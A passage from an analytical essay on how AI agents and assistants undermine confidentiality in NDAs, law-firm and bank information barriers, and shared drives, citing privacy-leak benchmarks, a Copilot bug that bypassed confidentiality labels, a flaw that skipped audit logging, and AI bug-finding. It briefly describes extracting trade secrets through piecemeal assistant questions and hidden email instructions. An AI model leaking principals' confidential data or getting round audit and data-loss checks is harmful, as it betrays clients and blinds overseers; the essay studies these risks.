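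Some owners have responded by banning AI entirely. Baker (2026), in *AI clauses in NDAs*, quotes a clause that forbids putting the information into any AI model, public or private, "whether for training, fine-tuning, inference, or any other purpose". Baker calls such bans unworkable because everyday products such as Microsoft 365 and Zoom now contain AI. Baker's employer, Carta, sells AI-based legal services and would lose business under a ban, but the point is sound. The usual compromise is to allow secure business systems that do not train on the data and to forbid public ones. Stephenson Harwood's *Confidential information, NDAs and AI* also recommends that only people entitled to see the original information have access to the AI's output, and that any confidential information in the output remain confidential.

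Storage is harder to control. Most NDAs require the recipient to return or destroy everything at the end, and often to certify this. Bloomberg Law's *Non-Disclosure Agreement Drafting Must Account for AI's Risks* (2026) argues that a recipient whose staff used consumer AI tools cannot honestly sign the certificate, because it can delete the chats but not the provider's logs and backups. The article proposes a duty to make reasonable efforts, with a certificate that lists what the recipient could not reach. This is more honest but gives the owner less protection.

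Some providers offer "zero data retention", meaning they store nothing after delivering an answer. Vinti and Choy (2026), in *AI Everywhere, Secrets at Risk*, warn that the system then loses its history and context, so the option may not be practical. An agent on a long project needs that history, even though the owner of the secrets wants it deleted.

A contract term that prohibits AI training is easier to write than to enforce after a breach. *Wait, You Trained Your AI on Diligence Materials?* (National Law Review, 2025) says that an NDA without such a term may let a recipient train its own models on a seller's documents, though it notes that courts had not fully tested the question. Once the information is in a model, a court can order the model destroyed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a less drastic remedy called machine unlearning, which reduces the influence of selected data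 but often leaves traces.

Most of these terms are meant to keep information from reaching the AI provider or its other customers, and have less to do with what the recipient's own agent remembers. A company could use an approved system that has strong security and doesn't train on the data, and still keep a searchable record of a competitor's secrets for as long as the NDA lasts. Bloomberg Law's article recommends that NDAs address agents but proposes no wording.

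### The same merger talks with a person and an agent

Suppose a pump manufacturer is thinking of buying a rival. The NDA contains the typical residuals clause, bans deliberate memorisation, requires the manufacturer to return or destroy documents, and allows it to use a secure AI system that does not train on the data. A vice-president attends two days of meetings and skims the rival's 200 customer contracts. The manufacturer's AI agent also attends, transcribes the meetings and reads every contract. The talks fail, and the manufacturer deletes its copies of the contracts.

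Six months later, the vice-president remembers that the rival earns more from servicing pumps than from selling them, and she roughly remembers three or four of its discounts. She recommends that her company expand its service business. The residuals clause allows this, and the rival accepted the risk when it signed.

If the agent saved facts at the same 18.3% rate as the proprietary models in *DyadMem*, its persistent memory holds about 37 of the 200 contract prices, but its transcripts hold all 200. A sales manager who knew nothing about the talks asks which of the rival's customers would be easiest to win, and the agent produces a list with prices and renewal dates.

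| Condition in the clause | The vice-president | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| A person remembers it | Yes | No, unless "persons" includes software |
| The memory is unaided | Yes, if she kept no notes | Doubtful, because software retrieves stored text |
| The information is non-tangible | Yes | Doubtful, because the memory is a file |
| Nobody memorised it deliberately | Probably | Unclear, because saving is automatic |

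The rival has the better argument, because the transcripts look like documents that the manufacturer should have destroyed, and the prices may be trade secrets. If a court agreed, the manufacturer would have broken the NDA, perhaps without any of its staff realising. If the court instead accepted that the agent's memory counts as residuals, nobody would have broken the contract, and the rival would have lost its protection without warning.

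In either case, the rival first has to discover what happened. It may see only that some customers have left, as they might have done anyway. If the rival sued, the agent's logs could show the sales manager's question and the answer, but there would be no such record of what the vice-president remembered.

A better clause would limit residuals to what a human remembers without help from an AI system or any other record, and would treat the agent's transcripts and memory entries as copies to be destroyed. Mayer Brown's *AI Notetakers* (2026) gives another reason to include transcripts, since they can circulate far beyond the people who were in the meeting. Even this clause would not stop the vice-president from asking the agent for a summary the day before the deletion and remembering the main points. The ban on deliberate memorisation might cover that, if the rival could prove why she asked.

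## Barriers between clients, teams and roles

NDAs protect secrets between companies, but law firms and banks also need to protect them internally, because they hold the secrets of clients who compete with, sue or plan to buy each other. They rely on information barriers, rules that keep staff from sharing information across clients or departments. Law firms call these ethical walls.

### Separate people, separate files and a written duty

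Suppose a lawyer who defended a drug company joins the firm that is suing it. American ethics rules generally treat the lawyers in a firm as if each knew what the others know, so hiring her could disqualify the whole firm. In many states, the firm can avoid that by screening her. It locks her out of the case files, tells her colleagues not to discuss the case with her, gives her no share of the fee and notifies her former client in writing. Locking the files is an explicit control, but the drug company's secrets are in her memory, and the firm can only order her not to reveal them.

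A bank has a private side, which advises companies on unannounced mergers, and a public side, which trades shares and publishes research. US law requires brokerage firms to keep written policies against the misuse of inside information. The two sides usually have separate offices and drives. When someone on the public side has to learn about a deal, compliance staff record this as a "wall crossing" and stop that person from trading on the information. A few executives and compliance officers sit "above the wall" and know about both sides.

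Law firms don't set up information barriers between most of their clients. The commentary on the American Bar Association's model ethics rules, which most states have adapted, lets lawyers in a firm tell each other about a client's affairs unless the client objects. Two teams that advise rival supermarket chains on their leases may therefore be free to read each other's files. They seldom do, so each client's information stays private mostly because the other team is busy and has no reason to look.

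### One memory on both sides

Walls and habits both depend on knowledge staying in different people's heads until someone speaks or opens a file. An AI agent can remove that separation in several ways.

| Arrangement | What the teams share | How information crosses |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for the whole firm | The agent and its memory | The agent retrieves it to answer a question |
| An agent for each team, with a common memory | The memory | One agent saves a note and another finds it |
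| An agent for each team, able to message the others | A channel | An agent includes too much in a reply |
| An agent for each team, all using a model trained on the firm's files | The model's weights | The model reproduces it when prompted |

In a bank, the first kind of agent would be above the wall, but unlike a compliance officer, it would answer questions from everyone. Colleagues who share one account with a commercial agent create a smaller version of the same problem. Jarin and colleagues warn that one user may be able to retrieve what another told the agent.

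In the law firm, suppose an agent helps the first supermarket team and saves a note that the team's client would pay up to $40 a square foot. A month later, a colleague who represents a landlord asks the agent what supermarkets are paying, and it gives her the figure. She was allowed to see the file, so the agent has broken no access rule. If she uses the figure against the supermarket, she breaches the firm's duty to its client, perhaps without knowing where the number came from.

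In Formal Opinion 512, its July 2024 guidance on generative AI, the ABA warned that "self-learning" tools could improperly disclose a client's information "even if the tool is used exclusively by lawyers at the same firm". The legal software company Zuva considers the passage on these tools the most problematic part of the opinion. Law Week Colorado's *ABA Warns Attorneys About AI Disclosures in New Ethics Opinion* explains that one lawyer's input can resurface in an answer to a colleague working on a separate matter. That colleague may be on the other side of an ethical wall, or may accidentally use the information for another client.

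Lawyers therefore need the client's informed consent before they put such information into a self-learning tool. They have to explain the specific risks and benefits, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. The opinion is influential, but the law firm Katten notes in *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* that it is not binding.

The ABA is concerned about "self-learning" tools because one client's information may reappear in another client's work. The same concern applies to an agent with a notes file, although a firm could argue that the agent is not "self-learning" because its model never changes. A searchable memory makes this reappearance more likely than training does, since it returns the stored text itself. Clients also can't easily give proper consent when the lawyer saves the note, because nobody yet knows which later matter will make it harmful.

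Financial regulators have discussed agents in more general terms. In December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, warned that agents might exceed their authority or unintentionally store, disclose or misuse sensitive data. A year later, it was pressing firms to tighten their controls on AI, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). Democrats on a congressional committee have asked the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission for the agency's view of agents that trade or give advice, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. They cited concerns about investor protection, market integrity and accountability, rather than the barriers inside a bank.

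### Contextual integrity

Barriers between departments are a rough version of a more general idea, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called contextual integrity in 2004. She argued that people keep their privacy when the flow of information follows the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Whether a flow is acceptable depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's pregnancy but may not tell the patient's employer.

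An information barrier approximates these norms by dividing people into groups and blocking information from passing between them. A personal assistant that writes to someone's doctor, landlord and bank has no such groups. The agent uses one memory for all these roles, so it has to judge every message separately.

In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested how well models do this. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, and gave them tasks such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease. For each task, the model saw all of the person's details and wrote a message to the recipient. To decide what belonged in each message, the researchers had GPT-5 judge every detail from the viewpoints of three people with different attitudes to privacy, and kept only the unanimous verdicts. On average, a message needed about seven details and had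 to leave out 84.

| Model | Details ever revealed in the wrong task | Needed details shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The first measure is strict because the researchers ran each task five times and counted a detail if it appeared even once where it did not belong. The 69.1% is therefore not the share of messages that leaked something. The leaks could still be serious. In one example, a message to a benefits coordinator included the user's divorce case number.

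The risk builds up with use, so a test of one message would miss most of it. GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1% of the details after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when it did each task five times. If every detail had been equally likely to leak each time, the last figure would have been about 40%, so some details probably leak repeatedly while others rarely do.

Telling GPT-5 to be careful reduced the leaks but also made it leave out more of the information the task needed. Models often chose the right subject but gave too much detail. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial details the office needed and revealed 14.3% of those the office did not need.

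These models are now old, and the benchmark has flaws. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that the public version lacks many of the labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Training can also change the results greatly. In *It Takes Two* (2026), a small model wrongly revealed about 26% of the details after 48 tasks, and a new training method kept the rate below 5%. In *Privacy Collapse* (2026), further training to be helpful had the opposite effect, and the model began to bring up private memories where they were irrelevant.

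### Memories that shape an answer without appearing in it

Information can also cross from one role to another by influencing an answer. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions, each accompanied by stored memories from other parts of the user's life that should not have affected the answer. The median model failed on 53% of the questions. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 4%, and a version of Qwen3 had the highest, at 91%.

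A model failed if a memory clearly distorted any of its three answers. The researchers had searched for questions that cause this, so the 53% failure rate doesn't measure how often it happens in everyday use. The answers went only to the user, so no secret reached anyone else. In a law firm, though, the same failure could let one client's affairs influence the advice given to another.

Filtering the memories more strictly, so that the software returned only those that closely resembled the question, cut the rate of these failures from an average of 50% to zero. But on a separate set of questions that did require a memory, it raised the failure rate from 20% to 97%.

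An outsider can sometimes detect this influence. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put random selections of 15 memories from one *CIMemories* profile into the context of Claude Opus 4.6 and had it write routine messages. They trained a small model to guess from a message whether a given memory, such as a health condition, had been in the context. It detected 64% of the memories that were there and wrongly flagged about 32% of those that were not. A second AI model, which looked only for memories stated in the text, detected 8%. With both models at a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the trained model detected 14%.

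The trained model could sometimes detect memories that the message never mentioned, but it detected only their presence. The attacker also has to collect many sample messages from the same model first. The test covered one profile and one model. It is good evidence that checking an agent's words can miss a leak, but weak evidence that outsiders could exploit the leak at a real firm.

Banks already face this problem with human analysts. If an analyst suddenly stops writing about a company, colleagues may guess that a deal is coming, so banks keep some companies on a secret watch list instead of openly restricting them.

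### Secrets that nobody ever stated

A barrier protects the files that someone has recognised as sensitive, but an agent with a long memory can also work out a secret from pieces of information that are harmless on their own. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called MemJoin to test this. In one example, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a third session shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. No single session reveals that the user is having counselling, but the three together reveal it, along with the place and date.

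The benchmark has 288 invented cases like this. Each ends with an ordinary request, such as a packing list or a message to a letting agent, that does not require the secret. The researchers tested six memory systems with the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and told the model not to volunteer private facts. They ran every case three times and counted a disclosure only if at least two of the three answers stated the whole secret and linked it to the right person.

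The model disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases when it used a memory system, and in 22.9% when it had the full transcripts in its context. The memory systems were safer partly because they lost some of the clues. But with A-Mem, the memory system with the most disclosures, there were 15 cases where the model revealed the secret from memory but not from the transcripts. Summarising and linking notes can combine some of the clues in advance.

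The links between records matter as much as their contents. When the researchers replaced the names and codes that tied records to the same person, but left the service, place and date visible, A-Mem's disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% in the 207 cases they compared. They also tried other remedies, with these results for A-Mem:

| Remedy | Secret disclosed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% |
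| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Names and codes that link records replaced | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Personal values masked | 0% | 5.2% |
| Only one record retrieved | 0% | 13.2% |
| Second model filters the answer | 0% | 27.8% |

The filter looks best, but it had information about what each task permitted, which a real system might lack. Its higher completion rate came mainly from tasks where success included leaving out personal information. The larger models in the study, up to 31 billion parameters, also completed few of the tasks, and they did not consistently disclose less.

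MemJoin is relevant to the last factor in the earlier model of harm, the chance that someone connects a fact with something else. The guess for an agent was 0.5. A weak model with the full transcripts connected the pieces and stated the result in almost a quarter of cases without being asked. An agent asked directly would probably do so more often.

A bank's compliance staff would put a merger file behind the information barrier, but they might not think to restrict the project's code name, a banker's flights or a room booking. A person on the public side would have to find all three and connect them, whereas an agent that manages everyone's calendars already has them.

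### Shared agents and separate agents

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a barrier between colleagues. The researchers wrote 265 scenarios in which a team makes a decision, such as who should take a job or whether a patient can go home. Some facts were necessary for the decision and others were private or irrelevant. For example, a scheduler needs to know that an employee is busy at ten, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. The researchers told eight recent models to put privacy first and compared three arrangements.

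Averaged across the models, a single agent that held everyone's information passed on 36.8% of the facts that were inappropriate to share. The figure fell to 26.4% when each person had their own agent and a coordinator carried messages between the agents, and to 19.0% when the agents messaged each other directly. Separation therefore reduces leaks but does not prevent them, because each agent still controls what it passes on.

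Using separate agents that messaged each other reduced inappropriate sharing but also made the agents less useful. Claude Fable 5.1's rate of inappropriate sharing fell from 40.3% to 11.4%, and its share of correct decisions fell from 83.3% to 71.1%. For GPT-6 Astra, inappropriate sharing fell from 19.3% to 11.9%, and correct decisions fell from 76.3% to 41.9%.

Giving the separate agents a shared memory reversed much of the gain. In tests with GPT-5.6 Sol without memory, facts reached someone who should not have had them in 15% to 28% of cases, depending on the privacy instruction. When the researchers gave each agent its own memory and added a shared one, this rose to 36% to 50%. The agents sent fewer messages, but they left private facts in the shared memory, where others could read them.

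The kind of fact made the biggest difference. With one shared agent, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on only 0.2% of personal facts that had nothing to do with the task, but 42.9% of those that looked relevant and were not. This is bad for law firms and banks, where the most damaging secret is often the one that most resembles the current work. For example, the supermarket's maximum rent looks relevant to the work of the landlord's lawyer, unlike its staff illnesses.

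The scenarios are artificial. About 19% of the time, human reviewers disagreed with the benchmark's labels on who should see a fact, so some of what the researchers counted as leaks is debatable. The study also had no comparison group of people doing the same tasks.

### People leak too

An obvious objection is that information barriers have always leaked. Bankers tip off friends, and lawyers talk about their work with other lawyers. The ABA's *Formal Opinion 511* (May 2024) addresses lawyers who do so at gatherings or ask each other for advice in online groups. Evans Legal's *Email List Discussions May Require Client Consent* explains that even a hypothetical question needs the client's consent if it is reasonably likely to reveal the client or the subject of the case. Colleagues can evidently piece clues together much as the agents in MemJoin did.

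Software also allows stricter separation than a law firm can impose on a lawyer's memory. A firm can give each client a separate agent that starts with an empty memory, and can delete that memory when the case ends. A system can also check who is entitled to a fact before the model sees it, as *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes, so that the agent has no restricted facts to leak. When lawyers know that two clients are in conflict, a properly separated agent is probably safer than a screened human.

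This argument depends on firms separating their agents, however, and many will want a shared agent because it can apply what one team learned to another team's problem. The firm also has to know where barriers are needed. It never set up a barrier between the two supermarket teams, because busy people did not need one. An agent that obeys the existing permissions would have no barrier between those teams either.

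Automatic checks can find some of the remaining violations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested a checking program that had complete information about the agent's surroundings, which few firms have on record. The program was rarely wrong when it flagged a violation, but it still missed some.

The number of leaks depends on the number of exchanges as well as the leak rate. Suppose 100 lawyers each have five risky conversations a week and leak something in 1% of them, which makes five leaks a week (these figures, and those that follow, are invented). If a shared agent answers 10,000 questions a week and leaks something in 0.1% of its answers, it causes ten leaks a week, twice as many as the lawyers at a tenth of their rate.

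### How to compare people with agents

A fair comparison would give the same tasks, workload, information and instructions to teams of people, teams with one shared agent and teams with separated agents. Researchers could plant a few distinctive, harmless facts on each side of a barrier and check whether they appear on the other. The judges should not know which group produced which text. The researchers would also have to measure the quality of the work, because a team could avoid leaks by never communicating.

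The test should last for months. People forget the planted facts, while an agent's memory keeps growing, so a one-day experiment would miss the main difference between them. The test should also include questions that a planted fact would help answer, because both people and agents are most likely to use the fact then.

A study comparing how often people and agents leak information would have to be large. If people leaked in 2% of tasks and agents in 4%, researchers would need roughly 1,100 tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and more if the same few people did many of the tasks. Firms could not rely on their existing records to count leaks, because those would include nearly everything an agent wrote but almost nothing that people said to each other.

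## Files that everyone may open and few people read

Information barriers protect the few files that someone has recognised as dangerous. Most other files sit on shared drives, where far more people are allowed to open them than need to. Security staff call this oversharing. It builds up over years but does little harm as long as finding a file takes effort. An AI assistant makes the files easy to find without changing who is allowed to open them.

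### How access spreads

Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, blames most oversharing on settings rather than malice and lists five common causes. People seldom decide that the whole company should see a file. Minasyan works for Microsoft, whose SharePoint software stores shared files for many large organisations.

| Cause | How it widens access | Remedy |
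|---|---|---|
| Site set to public | All staff can open everything on it | Restrict the site to a named group |
| Default link for "everyone" | People who share in a hurry accept the default | Choose a narrower default |
| Broken inheritance | A folder keeps its own permissions when someone tightens those of the site | Find such folders in a permission report |
| "Everyone except external users" | One built-in group covers all staff, including future ones | Replace it with the people who need access |
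| No sensitivity label | Software cannot tell that the file is confidential | Label files automatically |

Until 2023, when someone at the University of Tsukuba in Japan copied a link to a file, the link by default let anyone who had it edit the file. According to the university's *Changing Default Values for Sharing in SharePoint and OneDrive* (2023), the new default link works only for people who already have access. Links that staff had already sent out presumably kept their old settings.

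Several of these causes can combine in one folder. Suppose a human resources manager creates a site in 2021 for a planned reorganisation and limits it to six people. An analyst in finance needs one folder, and the manager shares it with "everyone except external users" because that is quicker than looking up the analyst's team. The company drops the plan, and the manager leaves. Her successor tightens the site's permissions, but the folder has separate permissions and stays open. About 9,000 employees can now read the draft list of redundancies in it, but for four years none of them does because nobody knows the folder is there.

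Microsoft calls the result of such shortcuts "content governance debt" and has heard about it from customers of all sizes. People also often remain in a group created for one project after they have changed jobs, which adds to the debt.

### Asking a question instead of looking for a file

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant whether anyone has ever considered closing her office. The assistant turns her question into a search, runs it with her permissions, reads the closest matches and answers from the draft list. She did not need to suspect that the folder existed. She was always allowed to open it, so neither she nor the assistant has broken an access rule. In the four-factor model of harm, the chance of finding the file has risen from almost nothing to near certainty.

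Skipenes, Blichfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Pilotere Copilot for Microsoft 365*, tested Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. They called it a clone of its user, with the same access, and found that it did not distinguish approved documents from drafts. The employee in the example might therefore hear about the abandoned closure as if it were still planned. The testers dismissed safeguards as utopian if they relied on all of the university's more than 70,000 users behaving in a certain way. The test involved a small group over one spring and a version of Copilot that is now old, but the assistant still uses its user's permissions.

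Some overshared files remain hard to find. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *Using Company-wide Sharing Links with Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024), creating a company-wide link does not by itself make a file appear in search or in Copilot. Microsoft (2025) told a customer that a person must first click the link, after which the file can appear in Copilot's answers to that person. Two colleagues can therefore get different answers to the same question. A file shared with "everyone except external users" does not require this click, so Copilot can return it to any employee unless an administrator has blocked it.

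Any employee with the link could read either file, but only one would turn up if an employee asked a plain question. An audit of a shared drive that counts the two together overstates the immediate danger.

### Closing the files again

The standard remedy is least privilege, which means giving people only the access their work requires. Applying it to millions of old files takes a long time, so *Secure and Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Ke and Minasyan, 2026) advises Microsoft's customers to hide the riskiest sites from Copilot first, then correct the permissions, and finally set safer defaults for new sites.

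One Microsoft setting, Restricted Content Discovery, removes a site from Copilot and company-wide search without changing who may open its files. The site is once again hard to find, this time deliberately. The setting's main attraction is that an administrator can switch it on immediately. It also hides useful files from people who need them, and Minasyan suggests using it temporarily while someone repairs the underlying permissions.

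When Microsoft tested the setting in May 2026, Copilot could still find files on a restricted site if the user had worked with them recently. In July, Microsoft announced that it would hide those files too. A stricter setting, Restricted Access Control, limits a site to a named group and overrides any wider permissions on individual files, so it would have stopped the other employees from opening the redundancy folder at all.

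Microsoft's automatic check for oversharing has a different weakness. By default, it runs every week on an organisation's 100 most active sites. This suits busy sites, but a forgotten payroll file is more likely to be on a quiet one. Administrators can order a check of any other site if they think of it. Another tool finds inactive sites and can archive them or make them read-only, but making a site read-only doesn't stop people from reading overshared files.

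Microsoft's rules also don't fully cover other companies' assistants. In the May tests, Microsoft asked the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to summarise particular files. None could open a file that the user had no permission to see. But when an administrator had told Copilot not to process a labelled file, the other three processed it anyway. Microsoft was testing its competitors' products, and a rule written for Copilot might reasonably not apply to them. Still, the tests suggest that customers who block Copilot from a file may be wrong to assume they have blocked other AI assistants too.

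Some versions of ChatGPT and Gemini also work from a copy of the company's files, with the permissions that applied when the copy was last updated. An employee who loses access to a file in the morning may still be able to get answers from it in the afternoon.

It is hard to estimate how much information is overshared. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* repeats an estimate by Concentric AI that the average organisation using Microsoft 365 overshares 16% of its business-critical data. Concentric AI sells software that finds and protects such data, so it gains from a high figure. The percentage also depends on which data counts as business-critical and how many readers are too many, which only someone who knows the work can judge. The estimate does not measure how often anyone opened the files or what harm followed.

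Microsoft (2025) acknowledged to its partners that when users come across confidential data by accident, they lose trust, and the IT department often has to slow or pause the introduction of Copilot.

### A confidentiality label that Copilot ignored

Explicit controls can also fail. Microsoft lets an organisation label an email "Confidential" and set a data-loss prevention rule meant to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label. In January 2026, customers found that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway.

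Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported it on 21 January, and Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an advisory dated 3 February. Copilot was picking up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected, though TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) notes that a sent message probably includes earlier messages from its thread. A fix was reaching customers by 10 February. Office 365 for IT Pros then tested the rule with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot correctly replied that it had found a message but could not disclose the contents.

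In its defence, Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see" (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). This seems true, since the emails were in the user's own folders. The notice also appeared on a support site for NHS staff in England, and the NHS told the BBC that no patient information had been exposed, according to TahawulTech.

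But the defence misses the purpose of the rule. The organisation had already decided that its staff could read these emails and that Copilot could not. It might have had a legal duty to keep personal data out of AI systems, or it might have worried that a summary would lose the label and be shared more widely than the email.

This failure was visible, because Copilot broke a written rule and some customers noticed. But a writer at Office 365 for IT Pros, whose own organisation was affected, noticed only when a reader mentioned it. Nobody outside Microsoft knows how long the fault had existed before the first report. The same writer observes that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have tested for the fault.

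Organisations also cannot always rely on their logs to show what went wrong. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes a flaw, since repaired, that let people use Copilot on sensitive files without leaving an entry in the audit log. Microsoft did not notify customers, so some may still have gaps in their records without knowing it.

### Alarms set to human pace

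Many companies try to catch theft with an alarm that goes off when someone downloads an unusual number of files. The alarm is an explicit control, but it depends on an unstated constraint on thieves. Someone stealing a manufacturing process has to find the relevant documents and take them, and the quickest way is to copy many files at once.

Extracting a trade secret through an AI assistant is slower than downloading files, but it looks like ordinary work. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes an employee who asks about one component of the secret at a time, over many sessions, and later puts the answers together. Each question looks harmless. The employee downloads nothing, and the answers may not resemble the original documents closely enough for software to recognise them.

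Suppose the alarm goes off at 500 files a day. If the employee asks 15 questions a day for 20 working days, and the assistant consults eight documents for each answer, it will consult up to 2,400 documents for her, but never more than 120 in a day. An alarm that counts only downloads would not register any of these documents.

Honest agents cause the opposite problem by setting off false alarms. An agent that checks a year of invoices for duplicate payments might open 5,000 files in a morning. If the alarm counts those files, it will go off every day until an administrator raises the limit or exempts the agent. With a higher limit, the alarm may miss a human thief who copies 4,000 files.

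Quinn Emanuel suggests that investigators look for a pattern across sessions instead of one large extraction. That is possible where the assistant keeps a log of questions, but it produces many false alarms because theft is rare. At a hypothetical company with 10,000 employees, five of whom are stealing secrets, a check on three months of questions might catch four of the five and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. Investigators would then have about 104 names, 100 of them belonging to honest people. To identify the four thieves, they would have to read many of their colleagues' private questions.

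The firm offers no figures on how often this kind of theft happens, and it earns money from investigating and litigating it. People also evaded such alarms without an assistant. The firm mentions a Google engineer, since convicted of economic espionage, who got past Google's loss-prevention systems by pasting source code into PDF files. An assistant makes the theft easier because the employee no longer needs to know where the documents are or think of a way to disguise them. An outsider who hides instructions in an email may not need an employee at all.

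### Published code that few people had read

Open-source software has been through a similar change on a much larger scale. The code is public, so anyone may read it and look for security flaws. Few people did, because reading code closely is slow and usually unpaid. The core of the Linux operating system has about 40 million lines. At only five words per line, one person reading at the speed of ordinary prose would need about 14,000 hours, or seven working years, to read it once, and careful reading would take much longer.

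Old flaws could therefore lie unused for years in code that was open to everyone. This protected users because attackers had limited time too, but the flaws remained for anyone who did find them. In a talk, Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, calls this the "artisanal era". *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the project offered rewards to get people to spend time looking for flaws. It stopped paying them in February 2026, after a flood of invented reports written with AI. Reports were still numerous later that year, but most were good.

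The number of security flaws fixed in Linux has also risen. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that each release used to fix about 500 catalogued flaws, but version 7.0 fixed about 1,000 and version 7.2 more than 1,500. AI tools found most of the recent ones. The great majority are minor or affect obsolete parts of the system. Maintainers removed some of those parts, which is better than leaving flawed code in place that nobody reads.

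The best-known of the new readers is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to about 50 organisations in April 2026 so that they could repair their software before similar models became widespread. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the model had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

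It is less clear whether the model is much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from working out how to use it. On tests that mostly measure the second skill, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Its successor, Mythos 5, was modestly better. The best models had nearly mastered every good test of finding flaws, so Epoch AI looked at what organisations had reported.

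Twenty-one large organisations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so spending on the search rose sharply at the same time. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them. Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, which other AI tools had already searched, and only one proved to be a security flaw, of low severity. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage comes more from raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter.

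The second part of that advantage now looks smaller. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the people who maintain the software had rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about security flaws and competes for attention with Anthropic's project, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own public list. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) goes further and denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, but gives no evidence.

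These doubts are about how much credit one model deserves, and they offer little reassurance to anyone who relied on the code going unread. If earlier models could already find the flaws, the protection had been weakening before April, and what remained of it depended on how few people had paid for the search. Mythos is also no longer the only model finding such flaws. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, recently helped to find more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects.

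The same attention threatens how programmers handle security flaws. Someone who finds a flaw usually keeps it private for up to 90 days while the maintainers prepare a fix. Clues to the flaw may already be public during that time, and it stays secret partly because few people notice them or understand what they mean. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now put such clues together, which leaves maintainers less time.

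Repairs have not sped up as much as discovery. By about September, Anthropic had counted 26,153 findings. Its public list showed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard showed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Stenberg says that each report to curl takes hours or days to assess, but that a confirmed flaw is usually quick to repair. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed flaws in all software passed 100,000 for the year on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. It also describes outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and two US government agencies that suggest hurried repairs are breaking things. However, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thinks the surge of AI-prompted repairs to Linux may have peaked.

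A company that searches its own shared drives will also have too few people to judge what it finds. Microsoft's permission report can cover about a million sites, but someone who knows what each file is for still has to decide who should be able to open it.

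## Public facts protected by the effort of collecting them

Anyone may sit in a courtroom, watch a car drive past or read a stranger's comments on a forum. People tolerate this because an onlooker who learns one fact about a person seldom learns the others. Someone's arrests, journeys and opinions can all be public without anybody knowing all of them, because collecting them would take weeks. Lawyers call this protection "practical obscurity". It covers facts that are not secret but are hard to find or connect. Flaws in public software code were also hard to find until AI tools began reading it. Programmers can repair a flaw once they know about it, but someone whose anonymous posts have been traced cannot become anonymous again.

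### Arrest records in scattered courthouses

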